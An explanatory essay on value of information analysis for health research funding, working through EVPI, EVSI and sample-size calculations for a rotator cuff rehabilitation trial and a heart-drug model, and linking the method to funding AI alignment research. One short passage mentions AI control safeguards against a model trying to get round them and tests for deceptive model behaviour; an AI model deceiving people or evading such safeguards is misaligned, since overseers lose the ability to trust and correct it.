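# Value of information analysis in health research and its use for funding AI alignment research

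## The decision the method serves and where it came from

Value of information (VOI) analysis is a method for estimating, before a study begins, the expected gain from having its results when making a decision. Statisticians and engineers worked out the theory in the 1960s. Health economists later used it to judge which clinical trials deserve public money, and they have tried it with research funders in Britain and the United States. Funders of research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, also have to choose projects before anyone knows the results, so medicine's experience is relevant to what they could calculate.

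### Two questions about one treatment

Suppose a health service treats a chronic disease with an old drug and could switch to a new one. The trials so far are small and followed patients for only a year. Patients keep arriving, and each must get one drug or the other, so the service must decide whether to adopt the new drug now. Separately, somebody must decide whether another trial would be worth its cost.

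In *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, an introduction written for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) separate the decision about which option to adopt from the decision about whether to fund more research. Saying that the evidence "isn't good enough yet" can confuse the two. Fenwick and colleagues hold that a risk-neutral decision-maker (one who weighs a possible gain and an equal possible loss the same) should adopt the option with the highest expected payoff, however uncertain that payoff is. Uncertainty matters for the research decision, because the funder needs to know how likely the present choice is to be wrong and how much patients lose if it is.

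Quantifying either decision requires a few terms. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, so ten years lived at 0.7 of full health count as seven QALYs. According to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), patients fill in a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Analysts then convert the answers into this weight using the public's judgements of how bad each state of health would be. QALYs let a health service compare a cancer drug with a hip operation. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, concede that QALYs rest on strong assumptions about how consistent people's preferences are, but still regard them as a convenient common measure.

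The cost-effectiveness threshold is the most a health system will pay for one more QALY. At £25,000, a treatment that adds half a QALY can cost up to £12,500 more than the care it replaces. According to NICE, the range is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. NICE (2025) reported the government's decision to raise it on 1 December 2025, with effect from April 2026, and says no earlier government had changed the core threshold in NICE's 26 years. The new range applies only to medicines and health technologies that go through a "technology appraisal", and NICE isn't applying it retrospectively to treatments it has rejected. Treatments for ultra-rare diseases have a much higher range of £100,000 to £300,000.

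The threshold is based on opportunity cost, since money spent on one treatment can't pay for another. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) criticise the rise on this basis in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*. NICE's own statements give them some support, because they list the life sciences sector and the broader economy among the reasons for the change, and neither has anything to do with what the health service could otherwise have bought. If the National Health Service (NHS) can buy a QALY elsewhere for well under £25,000, then funding a treatment that only just meets the threshold leaves patients as a whole worse off, and any estimate of the value of research based on the threshold will carry the same error.

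Net benefit is the health gained minus the health that the same money would have bought elsewhere, in QALYs or in money. Take some invented figures for the new drug. It costs £6,000 more per patient than the old one and adds, on the best guess, 0.3 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, £6,000 would have bought 0.24 QALYs elsewhere, so the net benefit is 0.06 QALYs, or £1,500. (At the old lower figure of £20,000 the drug would have exactly broken even.)

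A prior is a probability distribution that represents beliefs about an unknown quantity before the study. For example, experts might think the drug is equally likely to add 0.1 or 0.5 QALYs. This is a crude prior, and its average is the 0.3 above. Analysts normally use a smooth curve over the whole range of plausible values.

The last part is the decision model, a mathematical model that predicts the costs and health effects of each treatment option. Minelli and Baio give the example of a cancer screening programme. The analyst enters how common the cancer is, how often the test misses it or raises a false alarm, and what happens to patients afterwards, with and without screening. The model then calculates the total costs and QALYs of each policy, accounting for the QALYs people lose through false alarms.

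Whether to adopt the drug and whether to study it further are separate decisions. The new drug has a positive net benefit on average, so the service should adopt it. But there is an even chance that the true gain is only 0.1 QALYs, in which case treating each patient produces a net loss of 0.14 QALYs, or £3,500. The expected loss from being wrong is therefore £1,750 per patient. If the decision will affect 10,000 patients, a study that removed all the uncertainty could save £17.5 million on average, so a £2 million trial is worth considering. If it will affect only 100 patients, no study could save more than £175,000 on average, so the trial is not worth funding, though the service should still adopt the drug.

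If the prior instead put the gain between 0.25 and 0.35 QALYs, the true gain would still be uncertain, but every value in the range exceeds the 0.24 that the drug needs. No trial result could change the choice, so a trial to measure the gain would be worth nothing. Fenwick and colleagues make the general point that uncertainty about outcomes need not produce uncertainty about the decision.

In practice, the two decisions affect each other. A service that adopts a drug early weakens the incentive to run the trial that would have tested it. If adoption requires new equipment or buildings, the service can't recover that money if a later trial finds against the treatment. Fenwick and colleagues describe two intermediate policies. Under "approval with research", everyone gets the treatment while the study runs. Under "only in research", the service pays for the treatment only for patients in the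 study, which avoids the irrecoverable spending but may deny everyone else the better treatment in the meantime. I think this is a reason to answer the two questions in view of each other, but not to merge them.

In Britain, different bodies also make the two decisions. NICE issues guidance on which treatments the NHS should use, and the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which the government's health department funds, pays for trials. NICE has no budget for a trial when it finds the evidence on a drug limited, and NIHR has no say over adoption. Both have had some experience with VOI analysis, starting with pilot studies.

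### From decision theory to clinical trials

The theory came from outside medicine. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, at Harvard Business School, set it out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They studied a decision-maker who can either act on present beliefs or first pay for a sample. They showed how to calculate the sample's worth in advance by averaging over its possible results, assuming the best action is taken after each. Ronald Howard, an engineer, gave the idea its usual name in "Information Value Theory" (1966). He calculated what a firm bidding for a contract should pay to learn its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The answer depends on the money at stake as well as the probabilities, so a purely statistical measure of information is not enough.

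Medical uses appeared around 1980. In *Decision-Analytic Determination of Study Size*, Thompson (1981) used decision analysis to work out how large a study should be, with electronic fetal monitoring, the recording of a baby's heartbeat during labour, as the example. Around the same time, *Decision Analysis Assessment of a National Medical Study* described a model for deciding whether to fund an expensive national survey of infection control in the United States. The model weighed the survey's costs against the probability of a successful outcome, though a conclusive result would not necessarily benefit patients. The model's results helped the survey win official approval and funding, an early case of a formal model influencing how research money was spent.

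The version that health economists use today owes most to Karl Claxton, at the University of York. His doctoral thesis, *The Value of Clinical Information* (1996), began with diagnostic tests, which doctors usually rate by their accuracy. Claxton objected that information has value only insofar as it changes what somebody does next, so a very accurate test is worth nothing if the patient would get the same treatment whatever the result. He then applied the same argument to trials.

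He proposed two hurdles for trials. At the first, the funder compares the cost of the research with the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the expected gain from removing all uncertainty and therefore the most the research could be worth. The funder can reject any proposal that costs more than this. At the second, the funder estimates how much information and cost each additional patient would add to a particular study, which gives both the best size for the study and its net value. *An economic approach to clinical trial design and research priority-setting* (Claxton and Posnett, 1996) presented the approach in a health economics journal the same year.

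Earlier writers had used decision analysis to design trials, but, as Claxton observed, they counted only clinical effects and left out the cost of collecting the data. He included both treatment costs and research costs, and he valued health at the cost-effectiveness threshold already used to decide spending on treatment. A research funder therefore can't set its priorities without knowing that threshold. A higher threshold raises the monetary value of each QALY lost through a wrong choice, but it may also make the choice more or less uncertain, so the value of a trial doesn't necessarily rise with the threshold.

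Claxton's handling of the prior matters for anyone with little data. He allowed it to include expert judgement, and he expressed the strength of a belief as the size of an imaginary sample. A new trial more easily outweighs an expert opinion that counts for 20 patients' worth of data than one that counts for 200. One objection is that such numbers are made up. Claxton replied that every trial already relies on similar judgements, in the choice of treatments to compare and the size of effect to look for, and that writing them down at least lets other people criticise them. That seems right, though the numbers may still be poor estimates.

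### Why significance tests answer neither question

The usual way to plan a trial, then and now, is to fix two error rates. A type I error is concluding that two treatments differ when they don't, and designers normally hold its probability to 5 per cent. A type II error is missing a real difference, and the customary limit there is 20 per cent. The designer also names the smallest improvement that would matter, which is the minimum worthwhile difference (Claxton calls it the reference improvement). The number of patients then follows from a formula:

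n = (γ / ε)², with ε = δ / σ

Here δ is the minimum worthwhile difference, σ measures how much patients vary, and γ depends only on the two error rates. Halving δ quadruples the number of patients the trial needs.

Claxton first objects to δ. He argues that any improvement in health is worth having, however small, but as δ shrinks towards zero the required number of patients grows without limit. Designers avoid this by picking a δ well above zero, and they defend it in two ways. The first defence is that doctors are sceptical and need to see a big effect, but Claxton answers that the proper response to scepticism is stricter error rates. The second is that the new treatment costs more, so a tiny gain wouldn't justify it. Claxton accepts this, and proposes converting the extra cost into health at the threshold and subtracting it from the gain. What remains is net benefit, and any net benefit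 above zero is worth having, so δ goes back to zero and the sample size back to infinity. Because the formula leaves out the cost of recruiting one more patient, it gives no reason to stop, and the designer has to choose a stopping point arbitrarily.

Claxton's second complaint is that the error rates are the same whatever the consequences of an error. *The value of information and optimal clinical trial design* adds that a type II error rate of 20 per cent means accepting a one-in-five chance of wasting the money spent on the trial, even when the true difference is as large as the smallest important one. He also draws on Schwartz and Lellouch, who argued in 1967 that a type I error does no harm in a trial meant to guide practice. If two treatments are equally good, it doesn't matter which one patients get, so the error to avoid is choosing the worse treatment when they differ. This holds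 only if "equally good" means equal in net benefit. A drug that works no better than the old one but costs £6,000 more harms other patients by using money that could have paid for their care.

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, applied the same reasoning to the adoption decision. Suppose a trial of the invented drug finds an average gain of 0.3 QALYs, but the result isn't statistically significant. A service that keeps the old drug for that reason is still making a decision, and it has chosen the option with the lower expected benefit. The expected loss is 0.06 QALYs for each patient it treats. Conversely, a very large trial might find a gain of 0.1 QALYs with great statistical confidence, and adopting the drug would still be a mistake, because £6,000 buys 0.24 QALYs elsewhere.

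Statistical significance is also a poor guide to whether more research is worthwhile. A p-value, the usual measure of significance, doesn't account for how many future patients the decision affects, how much a wrong choice would harm them, or what the next trial would cost. The paper is still controversial, and *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post largely sympathetic to its theme, calls it "notorious". But its complaint is now common in the field. Heath, Hunink and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials*, say that controlling type I and type II error rates has limited relevance to policy makers.

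The argument is strongest where the service can reverse an adoption quickly and cheaply. If reversal is slow or expensive, the service may have good reason to wait for better evidence. The calculation should then include the delay and expense of reversal, and a 5 per cent rule is a poor substitute for including them.

### What an alignment research agenda is

An alignment research agenda is a programme of work on making AI systems behave as intended. In interpretability, for example, researchers study the internal activity of a neural network to find out how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people, often with help from other AI systems, to supervise work that is too long or difficult for them to check unaided. Those working on AI control develop safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access, that should limit the damage even if a model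 is trying to get round them.

A foundation, government institute or AI company that funds AI alignment research has a limited budget and incomplete evidence about which research agenda will help. Like the health service, it has to decide what to fund now and, separately, whether to pay for better evidence to inform later decisions. For instance, it could fund a test of whether an interpretability method catches deceptive behaviour that ordinary monitoring misses, mainly to improve next year's choice.

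The analogy is closest for evaluative research, which compares existing options, as a trial compares two drugs. Claxton designed his hurdles for this kind of research. Much alignment research is closer to developing new options, as in inventing a drug.

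## The four measures, worked through one trial

Claxton's two hurdles require an upper limit on what any research could be worth and the net value of one particular study. *Value of information analytical methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020), from the same ISPOR task force as Fenwick and colleagues' paper, gives formulas for both and for two measures in between. A trial of rehabilitation after shoulder surgery is simple enough to work through by hand.

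### What each measure means

The ceiling is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Write NB for net benefit, E for an average over everything uncertain, and max for taking the best option. Then:

EVPI = E[max NB] − max E[NB]

The first term is the net benefit the service can expect if it learns the truth before choosing. The analyst takes the net benefit of the best option under each possible truth, then averages the results. The second term is the net benefit the service can expect if it chooses today, by averaging each option's net benefit over the same possibilities and taking the option with the highest average.

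The invented drug described earlier is equally likely to have a net benefit of −0.14 or 0.26 QALYs per patient compared with the old one. A service choosing today would adopt it, with an expected net benefit of 0.06 QALYs. A service that knew the truth would keep the old drug in the bad case, for a net benefit of zero, and adopt the new one in the good case, for an average of 0.13. The EVPI is the difference, 0.07 QALYs per patient, which is worth £1,750 at £25,000 per QALY, the same figure as before.

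No real trial removes all uncertainty. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from one particular study of a given design and size. If X stands for the data that the study will produce, then:

EVSI = E_X[max E(NB | X)] − max E[NB]

Here E(NB | X) is the average net benefit given the data X. This average is inside the maximum because the service must still choose under some uncertainty after the study. The outer average, E_X, covers all the results the study might produce.

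Suppose a trial of the drug gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. After a favourable result, the drug's expected net benefit is 0.18 QALYs, and the service adopts it. After an unfavourable result, it is −0.06, so the service keeps the old drug and gets zero. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 0.09 and the EVSI is 0.03 QALYs, or £750 per patient.

A trial that is right only 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing. Even after an unfavourable result, the drug's expected net benefit would be 0.02, so the service would still adopt it. In general, if the same option is best after every possible result, averaging over the results gives today's expected payoff, and the subtraction in the formula leaves zero. For this drug, a trial has to be right more than 65 per cent of the time to have any value.

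The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from removing all uncertainty about one input or group of inputs, written θ:

EVPPI(θ) = E_θ[max E(NB | θ)] − max E[NB]

The EVPPI for an input θ has the same form as the EVSI, with the true value of θ in place of the data. It is therefore an upper limit on the value of any study that informs only θ. The EVPPI is most useful in models with many uncertain inputs, where it helps show which are worth studying.

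The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is the EVSI for everyone the decision affects, minus the cost of the study. With N for the number of patients:

ENBS = N × EVSI − cost

A study passes Claxton's first hurdle if it costs less than N × EVPI, and the second if its ENBS is positive.

### The ceiling for the shoulder trial

About 9,000 people a year have NHS surgery to repair torn shoulder tendons (the rotator cuff). Afterwards they normally wear a sling for four weeks. Under the alternative, early patient-directed rehabilitation, they take the sling off and start moving the arm as soon as they feel able. *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence* (Glynn, Gc and colleagues, 2024) estimated the value of RaCeR 2, a £1.8 million trial comparing the two in 638 patients. The applicants included the analysis in their bid, and NIHR funded the trial.

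The primary outcome is the score 12 weeks after surgery on the Shoulder Pain and Disability Index, a 13-item questionnaire scored from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). For their prior, Glynn and colleagues used a pilot trial in which early rehabilitation lowered the score by 5.5 points on average, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.8 to an increase of 8.7. They fitted a normal distribution to that interval, which gives a 22 per cent probability that early rehabilitation is worse. They also assumed that early rehabilitation has no extra costs or side effects, so any improvement in the score is worth having.

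On this evidence the best choice is early rehabilitation, and the loss to consider is the harm to patients if that choice is wrong. For two options whose difference follows a normal curve, an exact formula for the EVPI exists:

EVPI per patient = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

Here m is the size of the expected net difference, and s is its standard deviation. φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−m/s) is the probability that today's choice is the wrong one. The value of m is 5.5. The 95 per cent interval is 28.5 points wide and spans 3.92 standard deviations, so s is 7.27. Then m/s is 0.757, φ is 0.300 and Φ is 0.225, and the formula gives 2.18 − 1.24 = 0.94 points per patient. Multiplying the probability that early rehabilitation is worse (22.5 per cent) by how much worse it would be on average in that case (4.2 points) also gives 0.94.

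For 9,000 patients that makes about 8,490 points a year. Glynn and colleagues got 8,584 by simulation, which is close enough. Their figure is an average over possibilities that include a 78 per cent chance of no loss, an 8 per cent chance of losing around 10,000 points a year, and a chance of under 1 per cent of losing 210,000.

The loss recurs every year until somebody corrects the choice. Glynn and colleagues assumed that the evidence would stay useful for 20 years. They discounted later years at 3.5 per cent, so a patient treated in the twentieth year counts for about half as much as one treated now. After discounting, the 180,000 patients count as 129,449, and the expected loss is 123,467 points. But the trial takes 4.5 years to report and can't help anyone treated before then. That leaves the equivalent of 91,978 patients and an expected loss of 87,727 points.

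The 20-year time horizon is a judgement, since nobody has measured how fast shoulder rehabilitation changes. Halving it to 10 years would cut the ceiling by more than half, to about 36,700 points, because results would still take 4.5 years.

Dividing £1.8 million by 87,727 gives £21 per point. A funder can't easily compare this with another proposal's cost per death avoided, so Glynn and colleagues also made a rough conversion into QALYs. One point is worth 0.00471 QALYs, or less than two days of full health, so the trial costs about £4,500 per QALY gained. Both figures are best cases, because they assume the trial would remove all the uncertainty.

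The size of the effect is the only input this example treats as uncertain, so its EVPPI equals the EVPI. The conversion into QALYs is also uncertain in practice, but learning it exactly would be worth nothing to hospitals if the two programmes cost the same, because the one with the lower score would be better at any conversion rate.

Surgeons worry that early movement could tear the repair again. Suppose this risk adds a second, independent uncertainty to the choice, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation equivalent to 5 points (both figures are invented). The EVPI rises to 1.43 points per patient. The EVPPI is 0.94 for the effect on pain and disability and 0.34 for re-tears, so a funder who could afford only one study would look first at pain and disability. The two EVPPIs add up to less than 1.43 because in some cases the choice would change only if both facts were known.

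### How far to trust the prior

All of these numbers depend on one small pilot, which Chris Littlewood and colleagues ran in five English hospitals and published in 2021 as *Rehabilitation following rotator cuff repair*. They randomised 73 patients, of whom 20 later withdrew or had to leave the study, 11 of them because they never had the repair. Glynn and colleagues used the pilot's confidence interval to represent beliefs, which in effect assumes that nobody knew anything relevant before the pilot.

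There was other evidence besides the pilot. The RaCeR 2 protocol, *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of individualised (early) patient-directed rehabilitation versus standard rehabilitation* (Mazuquin, Moffatt and colleagues, 2024), cites the team's own review of 20 trials, which found no difference in pain and disability between early and standard rehabilitation up to 12 months. The protocol adds that the "early" rehabilitation in those trials was often closer to standard British practice. Glynn and colleagues chose the pilot because it matched the patients and treatments in question. That is a fair reason to give it most of the weight, but probably not all of it.

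Including the older trials could raise or lower the EVPI. If they narrowed the prior to an expected advantage of 2 points with a standard deviation of 3, the EVPI would drop by half, to 0.45 points per patient. If they only reduced the expected advantage to zero and left the uncertainty unchanged, the EVPI would triple to 2.90.

### From perfect information to 319 patients per arm

Glynn and colleagues stopped at the EVPI and left sample size as an extension. When all the distributions are normal, the extension is short and needs one more number, σ, the standard deviation of scores between patients. The calculation here uses an assumed σ of 25 points, which is plausible because Mazuquin and colleagues planned the trial with 30, a deliberately cautious figure from the upper end of the pilot's range.

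A trial with n patients in each arm estimates the difference with a variance of 2σ²/n. The service then combines the trial's estimate with the prior. Before the trial, nobody knows where the combined estimate will land, but its standard deviation is predictable:

s_n = s² / √(s² + 2σ²/n)

Replacing s with s_n in the EVPI formula gives the EVSI. A very large trial makes s_n almost equal to s. A small trial can't shift the estimate far from the prior, so s_n is small and the trial rarely changes the choice.

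The planned trial has 319 patients per arm. Its s_n is 7.02, and its EVSI is 0.87 points per patient, about 92 per cent of the EVPI. With 30 patients per arm, s_n falls to 5.44 and the EVSI to 0.44, about 47 per cent. The smaller trial has a lower EVSI because it needs a worse result to overturn the prior. Early rehabilitation would have to do worse than the sling by 4.3 points for the service to prefer the sling, compared with only 0.4 points in the large trial. Using the protocol's σ of 30 instead lowers the two percentages to 89 and 36.

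This calculation assumes that hospitals will choose whichever option the combined estimate favors. If they ignore results that aren't statistically significant, the trial will change practice less often and be worth less than calculated.

### Choosing the sample size by ENBS

At £25,000 per QALY, the bottom of the current range, one point on the shoulder index is worth about £118. The EVSI of the planned trial, for all the patients it can still help, is 376 QALYs, or £9.4 million. Subtracting the trial's cost of £1.8 million leaves an ENBS of about £7.6 million.

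That range may not apply to physiotherapy, because NICE is still waiting for the government to decide whether to extend it beyond technology appraisals. At the old lower figure of £20,000, the ENBS would be £5.7 million, so the trial is worth funding at either figure.

To find the best trial size, a funder needs to know how the cost changes with the number of patients. Glynn and colleagues give only the total cost, so we assume that half of it is fixed and the other half is spread evenly over the 638 patients, at about £1,400 each. For now, we also assume that a trial of any size takes 4.5 years.

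| Patients per arm | Share of EVPI | Value of the information | Cost | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47% | £4.8m | £1.0m | £3.8m |
| 100 | 77% | £7.9m | £1.2m | £6.7m |
| 200 | 88% | £9.0m | £1.5m | £7.5m |
| 319 | 92% | £9.4m | £1.8m | £7.6m |
| 638 | 96% | £9.8m | £2.7m | £7.1m |
| 1,000 | 97% | £9.9m | £3.7m | £6.2m |

The ENBS is highest at about 293 patients per arm, where the value of the information from one more pair of patients equals what the pair costs. But the peak is very flat. Any size between 200 and 400 per arm gives an ENBS within roughly £100,000 of the maximum, so a funder can choose a reasonable size without precise inputs.

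Time matters more than the table shows. The plan was to recruit the 638 patients in 24 months, and patients lose about £65,000 worth of health for each month the results are delayed. If a smaller trial recruited at the same pace and reported sooner, the best trial size would drop to about 180 patients per arm, with an ENBS of £8.1 million.

Rothery and colleagues also count the health lost by participants who get the worse treatment during the study. If all patients would otherwise have early rehabilitation, the 319 people given slings lose 5.5 points each on average, a loss worth about £200,000 in total. If hospitals would have kept using slings anyway, these patients lose nothing by taking part.

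Mazuquin and colleagues used a power calculation to arrive at 319 patients per arm. They wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8 points at the 5 per cent significance level, which required 297. Adjusting for patients' scores before surgery reduced this to 287, and allowing for 10 per cent of patients not returning the questionnaire raised it to 319. The calculation doesn't use the number of people who have the operation, so it would still give 319 if only 90 people a year had this surgery. With so few patients, even perfect information would be worth only about £100,000, and a funder using ENBS would reject the trial.

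The power calculation is also very sensitive to the 8-point difference. Manca, Premji and colleagues (2025) note in *Protocol for the economic evaluation of individualised (early) patient-directed rehabilitation* that published figures for the smallest important difference on this index run from 8 to 14. Using 14 instead of 8 would cut the trial by two-thirds, to about 104 patients per arm, which seems odd when nothing about the patients or the budget has changed.

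### Why near ties are worth the most

The planners of RaCeR 2 used a minimum worthwhile difference of 8 points in the power calculation and zero in the value calculation. The second value is zero because Glynn and colleagues assumed that early rehabilitation has no extra cost or harm to make up for. They also tested what would happen if it did.

The ceiling on the trial's value is 87,727 points when the minimum worthwhile difference is zero, 167,601 when it is 3 points, and 243,598 when it is 5. The ceiling peaks at a difference between 5 and 6 points, then falls to 171,395 at 8 and 112,250 at 10. So a treatment with some drawbacks can be much more valuable to study than one with none.

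The peak comes where the required improvement equals the expected improvement of 5.5 points. There, m is zero, the two options are tied, and whichever one the service picks has an even chance of being wrong. If the requirement is well below 5.5, early rehabilitation is the clear choice and new evidence will probably confirm it. If the requirement is well above 5.5, the sling is the clear choice. Patients might then miss a better treatment, but this becomes less likely as the requirement rises.

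Two treatments can tie in expectation and still differ in how good they are. With a standard deviation of 7.27 points, one of them is probably better by several points, but nobody knows which. When m is zero, the formula reduces to about 0.4 × s, so a near tie is worth studying only if the uncertainty is large. If hospitals already knew that the net difference was within half a point of zero, choosing the wrong treatment would hardly matter, so the trial would have little value.

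### Waiting for the result

RaCeR 2 has no published results yet. According to ISRCTN's *RaCeR 2* (2023), the trial's entry in a public registry, recruitment ended on 10 November 2025, more than five months later than planned. The trial follows each patient for a year, and the registry gives 30 April 2027 as the completion date. Manca and colleagues plan to run a new VOI analysis once the data are in, to estimate whether further research would be worthwhile.

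Glynn and colleagues assumed that patients would go on getting standard rehabilitation until then. By their own figures, the patients treated during the 4.5 years count as about 37,500 after discounting, and each loses an expected 5.5 points by wearing the sling, for a total of about 206,000 points. That is more than twice the trial's maximum value. With the more sceptical prior of a 2-point advantage, waiting would still lose about 75,000 points, while the trial could gain at most 42,000. Keeping everyone in slings while the trial runs makes sense only if the expected advantage is close to zero or early movement has harms that the index misses.

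## Full disease models and shorter substitutes

A formula was enough to value the shoulder trial because the decision had only two options and one uncertain input. Most treatment decisions depend on many uncertain inputs, so analysts build a decision model and estimate the value of research by simulation. This takes much more work, and the estimate depends heavily on what they put into the model.

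### Building a model and simulating it

Most decision models are decision trees or Markov models. Each branch of a decision tree is something that might happen to a patient, such as having an operation or not, and then surviving or dying. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and uses the results to weight the average of the costs and QALYs at the ends. Trees get unwieldy when events can recur over many years. A Markov model suits long illnesses better because patients move between health states at regular intervals, and the chance of each move depends on their current state.

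*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) includes a small example that compares a £110 chemotherapy with a £420 one that causes fewer side effects. A patient with side effects can be at home, in hospital, recovered or dead. Each day for 15 days, the model moves some patients from home to hospital, and others to recovery or death. The analyst then adds up the costs and quality of life over those days for each treatment.

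The next step is to give every uncertain input a probability distribution. Rothery and colleagues warn that an input without one is treated as certain, even if the evidence for it is thin. Inputs that depend on each other need a joint distribution. For example, *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) uses four numbers to describe how air pollution raises the risk of stroke. It treats them together because they are highly correlated and any new data would inform all four.

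Analysts need simulation even to find the average result. Suppose a patient's chance of surviving each year is equally likely to be 60 or 80 per cent. Running the model once with the average, 70 per cent, gives a ten-year survival of 2.8 per cent. Running it at 60 and at 80 per cent and averaging the results gives the correct figure, 5.7 per cent.

In each run, the computer draws a value for every input and calculates the net benefit of each option. Five invented runs, in QALYs per patient, are enough to show how the EVPI follows:

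| Run | Old drug | New drug | Loss from choosing the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Average | 7.0 | 7.2 | 0.08 |

The new drug has the higher average, so the service chooses it. That choice is wrong only in run 3, and the average loss across all runs, 0.08 QALYs, is the EVPI per patient. A real analysis might use 10,000 runs, but the calculation is the same.

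### The heart-drug study

*Priority setting for research in health care* (Philips, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) applied this method to glycoprotein IIb/IIIa antagonists, drugs that stop blood platelets from clumping. Doctors gave them to patients with unstable angina or certain heart attacks to reduce the risk of death or another attack. The model compared four strategies: giving the drugs as part of initial treatment, after a decision to open the blocked artery (by angioplasty, for example), at the time of that procedure, or not at all.

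Using the drugs in initial treatment cost £12,688 per patient and produced 7.7875 QALYs, compared with £12,119 and 7.6883 QALYs for usual care. An extra QALY therefore cost about £5,700, far below a threshold of £30,000. At that threshold, the strategy's net benefit was about £2,400 per patient higher than that of usual care, so choosing it was unlikely to be a mistake, and the EVPI was only £43 per patient. But nearly 60,000 patients a year faced the decision, so the population EVPI over 10 years, with discounting, was about £20.0 million.

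The figure ranged from £11.5 million, with a 5-year horizon and the same threshold, to £35.6 million, with a 15-year horizon and a threshold of £50,000. The horizon made more difference than the threshold. With the horizon fixed at 10 years, the EVPI was £22.2 million at £10,000 per QALY and £26.9 million at £50,000. The EVPI had a local peak at a threshold of about £5,700, where initial treatment with the drugs and usual care tied. It fell as the threshold approached £18,000 because the choice became clearer. It then rose again because each lost QALY was worth more.

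Philips and colleagues also calculated the EVPPI for groups of inputs. At £30,000, learning the true effect of the drugs in initial treatment was worth £17.7 million, and no other group of inputs had any value by itself. All of that value came from the relative risk of death in patients who didn't have the artery procedure during the acute stage, who made up about 95 per cent of patients at the time. A funder could therefore have ruled out a separate study of hospital costs, for instance, and looked for a trial that measured deaths.

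Clopidogrel, another drug that acts on platelets, was already known to be effective in these patients. When Philips and colleagues added it as a fifth option, initial treatment with the original drugs was still the best choice on average. But its lead over the next-best option halved, to about £1,200 per patient, and clopidogrel now had a one-in-three chance of being the cost-effective choice. The population EVPI rose from £20.0 million to £389.0 million.

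The research priorities also changed. The EVPPI was £112.2 million for the effect of the original drugs in initial treatment and £89.9 million for the effect of clopidogrel. These add up to only about half of the total, and no other input had value alone. Most of the rest probably came from learning both effects together, which is a good reason for a trial that compares the drugs directly.

Philips and colleagues then returned to the original four strategies and split the patients by their risk of future heart problems. For high-risk patients, initial treatment with the drugs was still best, and the EVPI was £87.1 million. For low-risk patients, it cost £416 more than usual care and produced 0.036 fewer QALYs. Usual care was the best choice for them, with an EVPI of £86.3 million. Giving the drugs to everyone would have lost about £1,500 of net benefit per low-risk patient. The service could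 avoid that loss using existing evidence.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

The result with clopidogrel is more than ten times the upper end of the range from £11.5 million to £35.6 million, even though that range looks like a reasonable allowance for uncertainty. The simulation varies the inputs and keeps everything else fixed, including the list of options and the grouping of patients. EVPI is therefore a ceiling on the value of research only if the model is right. Adding clopidogrel to the model would have led a funder to consider a £50 million research programme that they would otherwise have rejected.

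Leaving out clopidogrel is a mistake rather than an uncertainty, since anyone could have checked which drugs were available. Structural uncertainty proper arises when nobody knows which form of the model is right. For example, a drug's effect might last for life or fade when the patient stops taking it. Rothery and colleagues say that analysts often ignore this kind of uncertainty, which amounts to assuming that the model is perfect. They describe four ways of dealing with it:

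- Scenario analysis reports the results of several models side by side. It is easy to do, but it leaves the funder with several different answers and no rule for choosing between them.
- The analyst can turn the structural choice into an input, such as the number of years that the effect lasts. The choice then has its own EVPPI, which helps to show whether a study with longer follow-up is worthwhile.
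- Model averaging gives each model a weight, based on how well it fits the data or on expert opinion.
- Discrepancy analysis puts a distribution on the gap between the model's output and the truth. The analyst estimates the gap by comparing the model with outside data or by asking experts.

Analysing scenarios separately can miss the value of finding out which one is right. Suppose a drug's effect lasts in one model, giving a net benefit of 0.10 QALYs per patient, and fades in another, giving −0.08. Neither model has any other uncertainty, so each has an EVPI of zero. If the two are equally credible, the average net benefit is 0.01 QALYs and the service should adopt the drug. But finding out which model is right would be worth 0.04 QALYs per patient.

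Scenarios, extra inputs and model averaging all require somebody to think of the alternative structure first. Discrepancy analysis doesn't, but experts may have to guess the size of an error without knowing its cause. Rothery and colleagues say that methods for valuing research into structural uncertainty are underdeveloped.

### Why EVSI was slow

Calculating the EVPI takes only one set of simulations. The EVSI is harder to calculate because the service will choose after seeing the trial's results, which don't exist yet. The computer draws possible true values for the model's inputs, simulates the data a trial might produce if those values were correct, and updates the inputs in light of the data. It then runs the whole model thousands of times with the updated inputs to find the best option. It has to repeat this process for thousands of possible trial results.

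Simulating 5,000 trials with 5,000 model runs each requires 25 million runs. If one run takes a tenth of a second, the calculation takes 29 days for a single trial design.

Heath and colleagues in the Collaborative Network for Value of Information (ConVOI) tested four faster methods on three published models, including one with missing data and one with an observational study in place of a trial. The faster methods gave answers similar to those from the nested simulation, but took minutes or hours instead of weeks. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) describes the skills and data that each method requires.

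### Four faster methods

Mark Strong and colleagues' regression method starts from the saved simulation, a table with one row for each run. For each row, the computer simulates one trial and reduces its data to the summary that researchers would publish, such as the average difference between the groups. The analyst then fits a flexible curve that predicts net benefit from this summary. Rows with similar trial results replace the inner simulation, so the curve's height at each result estimates the expected net benefit after that result.

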